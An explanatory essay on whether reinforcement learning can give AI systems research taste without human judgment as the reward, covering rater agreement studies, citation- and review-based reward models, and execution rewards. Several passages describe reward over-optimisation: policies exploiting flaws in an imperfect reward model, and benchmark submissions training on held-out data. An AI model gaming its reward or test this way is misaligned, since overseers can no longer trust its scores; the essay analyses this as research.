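# Whether AI research taste can be trained without human judgment as a reward signal

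## What research taste is and how a reward could train it

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists in many fields use the phrase, usually about a colleague whose projects succeed more often than luck would explain. It has a fairly concrete meaning in machine learning, where progress comes largely from experiments. An experiment often means training a new model with one change to the recipe and checking whether the change helped. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on AI forecasting, reports that practitioners have compared this process to alchemy because nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will work. Researchers also have more ideas than computing power ("compute") to test them, so they have to choose which to try, and some choose much better than others.

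AI companies report that their systems already automate a large part of AI research, including much of the coding. It is less clear whether those systems can also learn to make good research choices. The standard way to improve a model's skill beyond what it learned from text is to reward good performance, but it isn't obvious who or what should judge whether a research choice was good.

### What the term covers

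*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems, splits research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. In one example task, a researcher selects training text for a small language model from raw web pages in nine languages, the largest of which has over a hundred times as much text as the smallest. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged over all nine languages. Deciding that multilingual data is worth a month of work is part of picking a problem. Designing experiments means deciding what to run first and what to run after that. A sensible first run uses equal shares for every language and no filtering, which gives later changes a point of comparison. Interpreting results includes deciding whether a tiny drop in error after the fourth change came from the change or from chance. "Experimental taste" means design and interpretation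 together, once the problem has been chosen.

Other researchers define taste differently. The machine learning researcher Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, introduces it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they define impact as a paper's expected citations. What it means to claim that an AI has taste therefore depends on the definition. A model that can predict which of two abstracts will be cited more has some taste in Tong's sense, even if it has never designed an experiment or interpreted a result.

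Taste is also separate from implementation, the work of writing code, debugging it and getting the experiment to run. A bad result can come from a poorly chosen experiment or from faulty code, and the result alone doesn't show which. To distinguish the two abilities, Jaffe and Sherburn have the model under test only describe experiments, while a second model, the same in every test, writes all the code.

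Research taste also differs from novelty. Tong and colleagues cite human evaluations in which language models produced novel research ideas but often could not tell the promising ones from those that were superficially new and trivial. A researcher can also show excellent judgment without novelty, by picking the right existing method and testing it properly. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn labelled contained a structurally new component, but their best model outdid the human experts.

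### Research as a series of bets

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, offers a more concrete way to think about research taste. He treats a project as a game of many rounds. In each round, the researcher spends time on an action and gets information that depends partly on chance. The aim is to find out as fast as possible whether the project can work and, if it can, to finish it. His main advice is to start with the parts that give the most information per unit of time, which often differs from doing the easy parts first.

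One of his examples has two tasks, both of which must succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failure shows only at the end of a task, starting with the easy one saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because the researcher can skip the hard task if the easy one fails. Starting with the hard one saves an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should come first.

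If failure can instead occur at any moment, at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length T without failing is e^(−λT). This must equal the success probability p, so λ = −ln(p)/T, or about 0.0035 failures a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one. The hard task now narrowly comes first. The right order therefore depends on how early signs of failure appear and on the success probabilities, which Steinhardt admits he made up and which nobody can estimate that well in practice. On this account, research taste is largely the quality of those estimates.

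He is equally insistent that interpreting a failure well means finding out why it happened, since the reason may rule out a whole branch of the search. If a proof or a system needs three steps and there are ten ways to attempt each, a researcher faces 1,000 combinations, or only 30 attempts if the steps can be solved separately, which they usually can't. Somebody who tries one combination and concludes that the approach doesn't work may have tested only a thousandth of it.

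Choosing experiments that are more likely to succeed saves compute. Suppose every experiment uses the same amount of compute, experiments succeed or fail independently, and the researcher needs one success. If each experiment succeeds with probability p, the expected number of experiments up to and including the first success is 1/p. Raising the success rate from one in ten to one in five therefore cuts the expected number from ten to five, which halves the expected compute. It also lowers the chance of having no success after ten experiments from 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) to 11% (0.8 to the tenth power).

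This is why taste can substitute for hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn measure this with a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the weaker researcher in the example takes the expert's place and the stronger one takes the model's, the multiplier is 2.

Researchers can earn a multiplier by stopping failing runs early as well as by picking better experiments. Suppose the one-in-ten researcher can recognise a failing run after a fifth of its length and never stops a good run by mistake. Nine failures then take 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 full runs and the success takes one, for a total of 2.8. The one-in-five researcher who lets everything run to the end needs five. Real projects are more complicated, since successes differ in size and each experiment changes what the next one should be.

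### How reinforcement learning works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, which receives a numerical score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. To train research taste this way, the policy would read a description of a problem and write a proposal for an experiment, and the reward would score the proposal. This requires a way to score the policy's proposals, but nobody has to write an ideal one.

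For mathematics and coding, the score can come from a known answer, a set of unit tests or a formal proof checker. Tong and colleagues point out that this is hard to extend to open-ended work such as proposing ideas, which has no answer key. The older method for matters of preference is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs instead of people, mostly because training uses far more scores than people could supply by hand.

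A raw score doesn't mean much by itself. Seven out of ten might be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Tong and colleagues use, deals with this by having the policy write several proposals for the same task and comparing each with the group. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

advantage of proposal i = (reward of proposal i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

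If four proposals earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last proposal more likely and the first less likely, and neither encourages nor discourages the middle two. To limit how much the policy changes, GRPO also removes the incentive to move it too far in a single update and penalises it for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

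### Why research is hard to reward

A reward is sparse if most attempts earn nothing. Suppose a policy in group-relative training writes eight proposals per task, and each earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The advantage of a proposal depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If one proposal in a hundred succeeds, all eight fail in 92% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the eight experiments. With a success rate of one in five, this happens in only 17% of groups, so the policy learns faster on tasks where it already succeeds more often.

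Olah thinks slow feedback is the basic reason people find research taste hard to develop. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of real feedback a year. He suggests that people collect quicker proxies, for example by listing ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. The ratings are less informative than carrying out the ideas, but he reckons such exercises can yield orders of magnitude more feedback. An AI lab can run many experiments in parallel, which people working alone cannot, but this doesn't make any single six-month result arrive sooner.

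Noise is the part of a score that comes from luck. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different results. Suppose proposal A is better than proposal B, and the typical variation between runs is as large as the true gap between them. If each is run once, A will score higher only about 76% of the time. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many runs, each using as much compute as the first.

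Delay also creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier choices caused a later result. A project might contain fifty decisions and end with one number. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, note that a single step towards a long-term goal may bring no immediate benefit and may even do harm in the short run. For example, a small test that rules out a bad approach produces no improvement, yet the project might have failed without it. If the reward credits all fifty decisions in a successful project, it reinforces the bad ones along with the good ones.

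Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score from an imperfect reward while the real quality stalls or falls. More data of the same sort doesn't fix it. For example, a reward model may associate ambitious wording with good ideas because the two went together in its training examples. Trial and error will then lead the policy to write ever more ambitious proposals, whatever their merit. Random noise tends to average out over many proposals, but a consistent error like this doesn't, and training steers towards it. Measured scores can be exploited too. Among the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn threw out for breaking the rules, the most common offence was training on the data reserved for checking progress. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy limits how far a policy can exploit such errors, but it also limits how far the policy can improve.

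### Where human judgment enters

Human ratings avoid several of these difficulties. A mentor can score a proposal in minutes, give a weak one a 3 instead of a zero, and comment on one decision out of fifty. Whether training can do without that help depends heavily on what counts as help. People can be involved at five points in the process.

| Where people enter | What it looks like for research proposals | Fresh judgment that further training needs | Weak reading | Strict reading |
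|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each output | A senior researcher scores every proposal the policy writes | One rating per proposal | Excluded | Excluded |
| Supplying ratings for a reward model | Researchers compare some thousands of proposals, and a reward model imitates their preferences | A new batch when the policy starts writing proposals unlike those the researchers saw | Excluded | Excluded |
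| Leaving a record | Scientists cite papers for their own purposes, and a developer turns the citations into scores | None to order; the record grows at the community's pace | Excluded | Excluded |
| Choosing the metric and the tasks | A team decides that lower prediction error on nine languages counts as success | One decision per task | Allowed | Excluded |
| Writing the text used in pretraining | Researchers publish the papers, code and arguments that the model learned from | None, once pretraining is over | Allowed | Excluded |

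On the weak reading, a reward is free of human judgment if nobody's opinion of the research affects the score, whether directly, through a reward model, or through a record of that opinion. People may still choose what to measure, and the model may still have learned from human writing. The strict reading rules out both of these as well.

No language model trained on human text could satisfy the strict reading. Even AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, would fail, because people picked the games and the rules for winning. Under the weak reading, the question remains open, but a fair amount of human judgment still enters, because whoever decides that prediction error is what to reduce has already exercised some research taste.

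AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, is a successful example of training on the weak reading. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with a formal proof checker providing the reward. People supplied the initial proofs and the rules of proof, but no one had to judge the new proofs.

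Silver and Sutton draw a different line, between human "prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences, and "grounded" rewards, which measure the action's effects in the world. One of their examples of prejudgement is an expert rating a proposed experiment. But grounded rewards can come from people. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is giving grounded feedback on the recipe, and Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals. By that standard, citations might well count as grounded, since they come after other scientists have read the work and perhaps built on it. Citations are still human judgments of research, though, so a reward can be grounded in their sense and still fail the weak test.

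### The bottleneck argument

The case for thinking that human judgment will hold AI research taste back runs as follows, with "human judgment" taken in the weak sense.

1. Superhuman taste must come from training on some reward. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human researchers, and Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation by itself can go beyond them on many important tasks.
2. Rewards free of human judgment are too sparse, slow or noisy to do the job. Most research ideas fail, the important results take months, and luck blurs the differences between good choices and mediocre ones.
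3. So the reward must draw on human judgment, through ratings, a reward model or a record such as citations.
4. Human judgment is scarce and does not exceed human level. Tong and colleagues observe that taste is concentrated among highly experienced researchers, whose expertise usually covers only a few specialised fields. And an agent that depends on a human rater, in Silver and Sutton's view, cannot discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.
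5. So human input continues to limit taste, however much compute a developer adds.

Premise 4 combines a claim about how scarce good human judgment is with a claim about how good that judgment is, and the two have different consequences. If scarcity is the only problem, a model's taste improves as fast as people can supply new ratings, and hiring more experts or using each rating more efficiently would speed it up. If the problem is the quality of the judgment, adding more raters of the same quality doesn't help, and the model's taste levels off somewhere near that of the best rater.

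Somebody can also accept premise 4 and reject the conclusion. Silver and Sutton, for example, believe in the ceiling, and it is their main reason for wanting to move away from human ratings. But they disagree with premise 2, because they expect plenty of grounded signals once AI systems can act in the world and observe what happens.

Forecasts of a fast AI takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from roughly human-level to far beyond any person, depend on AI becoming better than the best researchers at selecting experiments. *When Decades Become Days* points out that the pace of one such scenario, AI 2027, leaves experts little time to contribute. If improving AI's research taste requires waiting for human judgment, these forecasts lose one of their main sources of acceleration. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, the speed of takeoff after coding is automated depends heavily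 on how quickly taste improves.

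## Expert ratings, citations and peer reviews as the reward

The most direct way to score a research proposal is to ask an experienced researcher, but researchers disagree. If two of them read the same pair of proposals and prefer different ones, at least one of them is giving the policy an incorrect reward.

### How far researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement in AI safety research, where few questions have a metric that could settle them. The study began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have prompted them, and later wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.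 Four researchers covered each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% among judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. Strongly confident judgments before discussion agreed 59% of the time, and judgments after discussion, regardless of confidence, agreed 49% of the time. The 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

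To build a benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement to 83% but left 18 pairs, so they added pairs of proposals that answered different questions. This gave them 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experienced researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The estimate is slightly artificial because, for many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they took each score from someone who might not have seen the other proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

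AI models did worse. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 48% of the time at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort, while nearly all the others scored within the range of chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% only narrowly beats guessing. Part of the shortfall arose because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

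In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. One also calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. So the benchmark doesn't settle whether models have worse taste than individual researchers. Its figures on how much the researchers agreed are more useful here, because they indicate how well such ratings would work as a reward.

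### What disagreement does to a reward

Suppose each rater picks the better of two proposals with probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 53% then implies that each rater is right about 62% of the time, and a rate of 68% implies about 80%. Agreement that looks like pure noise can therefore hide some real information, but extracting it is expensive. It takes a majority vote of eleven raters at 62% to match a single rater at 80%.

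During training, a rater who is right 62% of the time reinforces the worse proposal 38% of the time. Most of the updates cancel, leaving a net push towards better proposals of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, compared with 0.60 for a rater who is right 80% of the time and 1 for a perfect rater. Training on the less accurate ratings can still work, but the policy needs many more of them to learn the same thing.

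Filtering out doubtful judgments improves the signal but discards most of the data. Baig and colleagues scheduled four researchers to spend two and a half hours each on every batch of five questions. For 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs, or about an hour per pair.

The filters also keep the easy pairs, because requiring scores to differ by two points removes pairs of proposals that are close in quality. Group-relative training depends on comparing such pairs, since one policy's proposals for the same task will often be close. A reward that can tell good proposals from bad ones may be little help in choosing between two good ones.

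### One researcher's taste as a reward model

A developer can avoid some of this disagreement by learning a single researcher's taste. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had language models write five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to +2 by how much they liked them. Three language models also rated the ideas, as stand-ins for more researchers. *TIGER* then trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model for each of the five raters to predict that rater's scores and rankings.

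They then froze the reward model and used it to train a smaller policy with GRPO. The policy wrote eight ideas per request, and each idea earned the reward

R = s_taste − p_faith − p_nov − p_feas − p_sig − p_coh − p_fmt − p_len

The first term is the predicted rating. The next five are penalties from a separate language model, the quality judge, which scores each idea from 0 to 4 on whether it represents earlier work accurately, adds something new, is feasible, would matter if it succeeded and is coherent. A score of s lowers the reward by (4 − s)/4, so a feasibility score of 3 lowers it by 0.25. The last two terms penalise a wrong format and excessive length. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches its maximum of 2 at 4,000.

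Before the reward model scores an idea, another frozen model rewrites it in neutral language. The rewrite removes promotional wording and unsupported certainty but is meant to keep the scientific content. This reduces the reward for ambitious wording, but it would leave a fashionable but empty idea unchanged.

The reward models learned the two PhD researchers' preferences fairly well. On requests outside the training set, they ordered 77% and 80% of idea pairs as their respective researchers had. Each researcher's reward model also predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time, so most of what it had learned was common to both. The reward model that imitated Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the language-model raters, predicted the two researchers' preferences only 54% and 46% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the reward models for language-model raters also received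 a review of the literature. Still, this is a reason not to assume that a language model can replace human raters without changing the taste that is learned.

The evidence for the finished policies is weaker. The PhD researchers compared ideas from the policies trained on their ratings with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. One preferred the trained policy in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would favor the trained policies in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

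Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, another of the language-model raters, as the judge, and the policies had trained on a reward model of Terra's own ratings. Terra chose the full version in 45 of 76 comparisons against the version without neutral rewriting, in 51 against the version without the taste term, and in 69 against the version without the quality judge. That last policy had trained on predictions of Terra's ratings with only format and length to restrain it, so its losing about nine times in ten by Terra's own judgment is consistent with over-optimisation. The remedy was a set of generic quality checks, which don't measure any particular researcher's taste.

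With regard to the bottleneck argument, it is encouraging that the method used so little human effort. Each PhD researcher supplied one batch of 2,000 ratings, and the policy then trained without any more. It is less clear how long a policy can train on one batch before its ideas stop resembling those the researchers rated.

### Citations as the reward

Citations already provide a much larger record of scientists' preferences. Tong and colleagues turned that record into a reward with a three-step method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback.

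The first step was to build pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024. Each pair matched two papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time, and the more cited one was labelled as better. The matching was needed because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Pairs qualified only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs without using human raters.

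Next, they trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict the labels. It reads two titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This resembles training on mathematics problems, because the correct answers are already known, in this case from the citation record.

The last step trains the policy, Scientific Thinker. It reads a recent paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other. In a group of G ideas, the reward is the share of its comparisons that an idea wins:

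r = wins / (G − 1)

Five ideas give ten comparisons, and an idea that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. The average reward in any group is 0.5, so the reward shows which idea is best but not whether all five are poor.

Tong and colleagues tested how well Scientific Judge's learning transferred. The table gives results for their larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives it in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

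| Test of Scientific Judge | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period that it had not seen | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores from Altmetric | 78.1% | 86.3% |

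The gains on later papers and on peer-review scores are good evidence that the model learned more than patterns specific to one dataset, but they don't show that it can judge closely matched pairs. In the first row's test, the two citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count, which is a stricter filter than in training. The high scores before training suggest that many pairs in the other tests were fairly easy too.

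Scientific Thinker is harder to assess. Three language models compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and the majority chose the trained version for 81.5% of papers. But when Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with an untrained model, the resulting policy still won 73.0% of its comparisons. Much of the improvement therefore came from optimising for what a language model rates highly, and the citation data added a smaller amount. The citation data made a bigger difference on papers from later in 2025, where the win rate was 83.0% with it and 70.5% without it.

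Nobody carried out any of the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and no human researcher judged them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that language-model judges vary a lot in reliability between tasks and need to be checked against people. It also cites findings that language models' reviews of papers focus on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty. A win rate among language-model judges is weak evidence of better taste, given how poorly Haiku's ratings predicted those of the two PhD researchers.

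### What a citation count measures

A citation is an indirect human judgment. It has an advantage over a rating because some citations come from people who tried the method and found that it worked, so the citation count partly reflects experimental results. Other citations are there because the paper is famous or because everyone else in the subfield cites it. The count combines all of these, and training a model to predict it doesn't reward the model for telling them apart.

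Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations because they take years to accumulate, depend on venue prestige and authors' networks, and reflect events that nobody could have foreseen when deciding whether to pursue the idea.

Tong and colleagues don't show Scientific Judge author names. It outperformed the untrained model by 8 to 12 percentage points in tests on 541 pairs that controlled for author and institution and 245 pairs with closely matched topics, so reputation and broad subject matter can't account for all of its advantage.

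Fashion is harder to rule out. In one example from the paper, Scientific Judge picks a paper on a training algorithm over one on synthetic data, partly because algorithms stay relevant for longer in a fast-moving field. Its reasoning also includes "citation momentum". This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it forecasts what other researchers will pay attention to. Tong and colleagues take the model's success on Altmetric scores as a sign that it learned transferable patterns of community feedback, but an ability to predict popularity would transfer to online attention just as well.

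Citations take years to accumulate, which limits even the best of these tests. Tong and colleagues define impact over all future years, but for the 2025 papers they had only the citation counts from 22 July 2026, when those papers were about seven to nineteen months old. A policy trained on early citations will favour ideas that catch on quickly and undervalue work that the field takes a decade to appreciate. Waiting for better labels would make the reward take longer to obtain than the results of most experiments.

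### Peer reviews and journals

Peer reviews arrive within months and are written by people who have read the paper. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 to predict the average reviewer rating from an abstract. On 100 submissions to the 2025 conference, the model correctly predicted whether the rating was above or below 5.5, roughly the boundary between acceptance and rejection, 72% of the time. Three researchers with reviewing experience got 65% right, and GPT-5 got 53%. The sample is large enough to make the model's lead over GPT-5 convincing, but not its lead over the researchers.

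Yu and colleagues use the reward model as a filter. Their system proposes an idea for an algorithm, discards it if the predicted rating is too low, and otherwise writes the program and measures how well it performs. The ratings save computation but don't train the model that generates the ideas.

One test by Yu and colleagues allows a rare comparison between predicted ratings and what happened when the ideas ran. The problem was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The filter rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 failed to execute and 43 ran successfully, and Yu and colleagues count this as 71.5% accuracy. They also report that only 28.9% of ideas executed successfully here. If that figure covers the ideas that passed the filter, as the wording suggests, about 71% of the accepted ideas failed too, and the filter would have been no better than discarding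 ideas at random. Failure to execute is also a crude test of an idea, because it can come from faulty code.

They acknowledge that reviewers mostly assess how novel, sound and clear a paper seems at submission, and that none of these is the same as whether the idea turns out to be useful. A narrower label might help with part of this problem. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness alone. The dataset tests whether a model can spot a methodological flaw before anyone spends compute on the proposal, but it doesn't test judgments of importance or novelty.

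Gong and colleagues trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a paper, given only its research question and theoretical framing. The papers came from eight social sciences. A summary of 48 studies found that individual reviewers agree only slightly more than they would by chance (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Gong and colleagues argue that the publishing system as a whole is still fairly consistent, because it combines thousands of noisy judgments over decades.

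Their results support this. In management research, a small trained model predicted 59.2% of decisions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of 31.1% for current frontier models. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, with about three voting on each paper, reached 41.6%, even though people like them had made the decisions being predicted.

### Whether a model can surpass its raters

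Premise 4 of the bottleneck argument is that human judgment is scarce and does not exceed human level. Citations and publication records weaken the claim about scarcity, because they supply hundreds of thousands of labels at almost no cost. The management study challenges the claim about level. If training could only copy its raters, the model should not have outperformed the editors.

A simple calculation shows how a learner can do better. Suppose three raters each pick the better proposal 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

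0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such raters, the figure is 90%. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings benefits in a similar way, because it can't predict each rater's random errors and so learns the pattern that the ratings have in common. For the same reason, a model trained on a single rater's judgments can surpass that rater if the rater's errors are random.

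How much averaging ratings helps depends on why raters are wrong. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. These errors should largely average out. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Averaging these gives the typical expectation in the field, which may be wrong. In 21% of cases the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and it isn't obvious that either of them was wrong.

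Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. Suppose that in one pair out of five, the worse proposal sounds so appealing that every rater chooses it. On the other pairs, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each rater is still right 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of the time overall, as before. A majority of three is right 77% of the time, close to the 78% from independent raters. But adding more raters can never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because every rater is wrong on the other 20% of pairs.

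A shared bias is hard to detect because it increases agreement between raters. Independent raters with 70% accuracy agree 58% of the time, while the raters with the shared bias agree 82.5% of the time, so anyone who judged the two panels by agreement would choose the biased one. Keeping only the pairs on which all three biased raters agree would raise the share of misleading pairs from 20% to 27%, because these raters always agree on the misleading pairs. High agreement, such as the 77% in the safety benchmark, could therefore reflect either good judgment or a shared mistake.

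Ideas that only sound good are usually easier to find than good ones, so over-optimisation can increase the misleading cases from a fifth to a much larger fraction of what the policy writes.

Gong and colleagues measure success by the journal's tier, so a model that had learned every prejudice of the leading journals would get a perfect score. Their model predicted the tier better than the experts did, but the study can't show whether the journals' judgments were right. The experts also worked without the methods and results they would normally see. The 72% result from Yu and colleagues can't show whether the underlying judgments were right either, because their model predicted reviewers' ratings.

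A policy trained on a researcher's ratings could also learn to write better proposals than the researcher, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have thought of, and a policy can write a thousand ideas for every one that a researcher writes. The limit that Silver and Sutton describe still applies, since the ratings don't reward a policy for proposing a good idea that all its raters would dismiss.

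How much human judgment limits a model trained on expert ratings depends on the kind of error in the ratings. Random errors average out with enough ratings, but errors the raters share continue to limit the model, and measuring them requires information from outside the panel.

### Ratings before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas by having people carry them out. In their earlier study, experts in natural language processing had rated ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The experts found the AI ideas more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness. For the new study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and were randomly assigned an idea from it. Nineteen received an idea by a human expert, and 24 received one by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.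 The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
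| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell far more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, and the difference is statistically significant. The human ideas ended up ahead on every measure, but that reversal is less certain because it isn't significant when each idea counts once. Careless execution probably doesn't explain the AI ideas' larger drop, since reviewers rated code quality equally in both groups and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

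Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before execution was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A reward model that imitated the first set of reviewers would have learned to prefer the AI ideas by more than a point for effectiveness. The reviewers shared this bias, so adding more of them would not have removed it, and it favoured text from a language model, which is all that a policy produces.

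The study is a limited guide to current systems because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, all the ideas came from one field, and newer models may write proposals that hold up better. The second set of scores was also human judgment, although the reviewers had experimental results by then. Even so, the first set of scores would be a poor reward. The reviewers were experts rating ideas in their own field, yet they were wrong in a consistent direction, and it took about 4,400 hours of skilled work to discover this.

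## Measured experiment results as the reward

People take far too long to carry out research ideas for the results to serve as a training reward, but coding models can now do most of the work. The policy writes an idea, a program called an executor turns it into code and runs the experiment, and the measured result becomes the reward. This is called an execution reward, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the idea.

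### From a proposal to a score

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built this loop for two problems in language-model training. One is a pretraining task from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The time needed to reach that target would vary widely between ideas, so they gave every run 25 minutes and used 1/loss as the reward, where the loss is the prediction error on text held back from training.

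The post-training task is to find a better algorithm than GRPO for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward is the best accuracy reached on held-out problems within a fixed training time. GRPO is both the baseline for this task and the method that trains the policy.

The executor has three parts. The implementer uses a coding model to generate ten versions of the code change, allows up to two revisions of any version that doesn't fit the existing code, and passes on the first version that fits. The scheduler finds free GPUs. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the results. An idea gets a reward of zero if its experiment doesn't produce a valid result.

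Because of those zeros, the reward measures coding skill as well as the quality of the idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the post-training task, 84% ran successfully, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. Using one executor for every idea, as Jaffe and Sherburn do in their benchmark, makes the scores comparable but still penalises ideas that are hard to code.

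### Searching with measured results

Si and colleagues first used the scores without training the model that proposed the ideas. In their execution-guided search, a model proposes 50 or 80 ideas, the executor tests them, and the model sees earlier ideas and their scores before proposing the next batch. At first, half of each new batch combines ideas that beat the baseline, and the other half must differ from what the model has already tried. The share of combinations then grows. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

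| | Post-training: accuracy | Pretraining: minutes to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 |
| Execution-guided search | 69.4% | 19.7 |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 |

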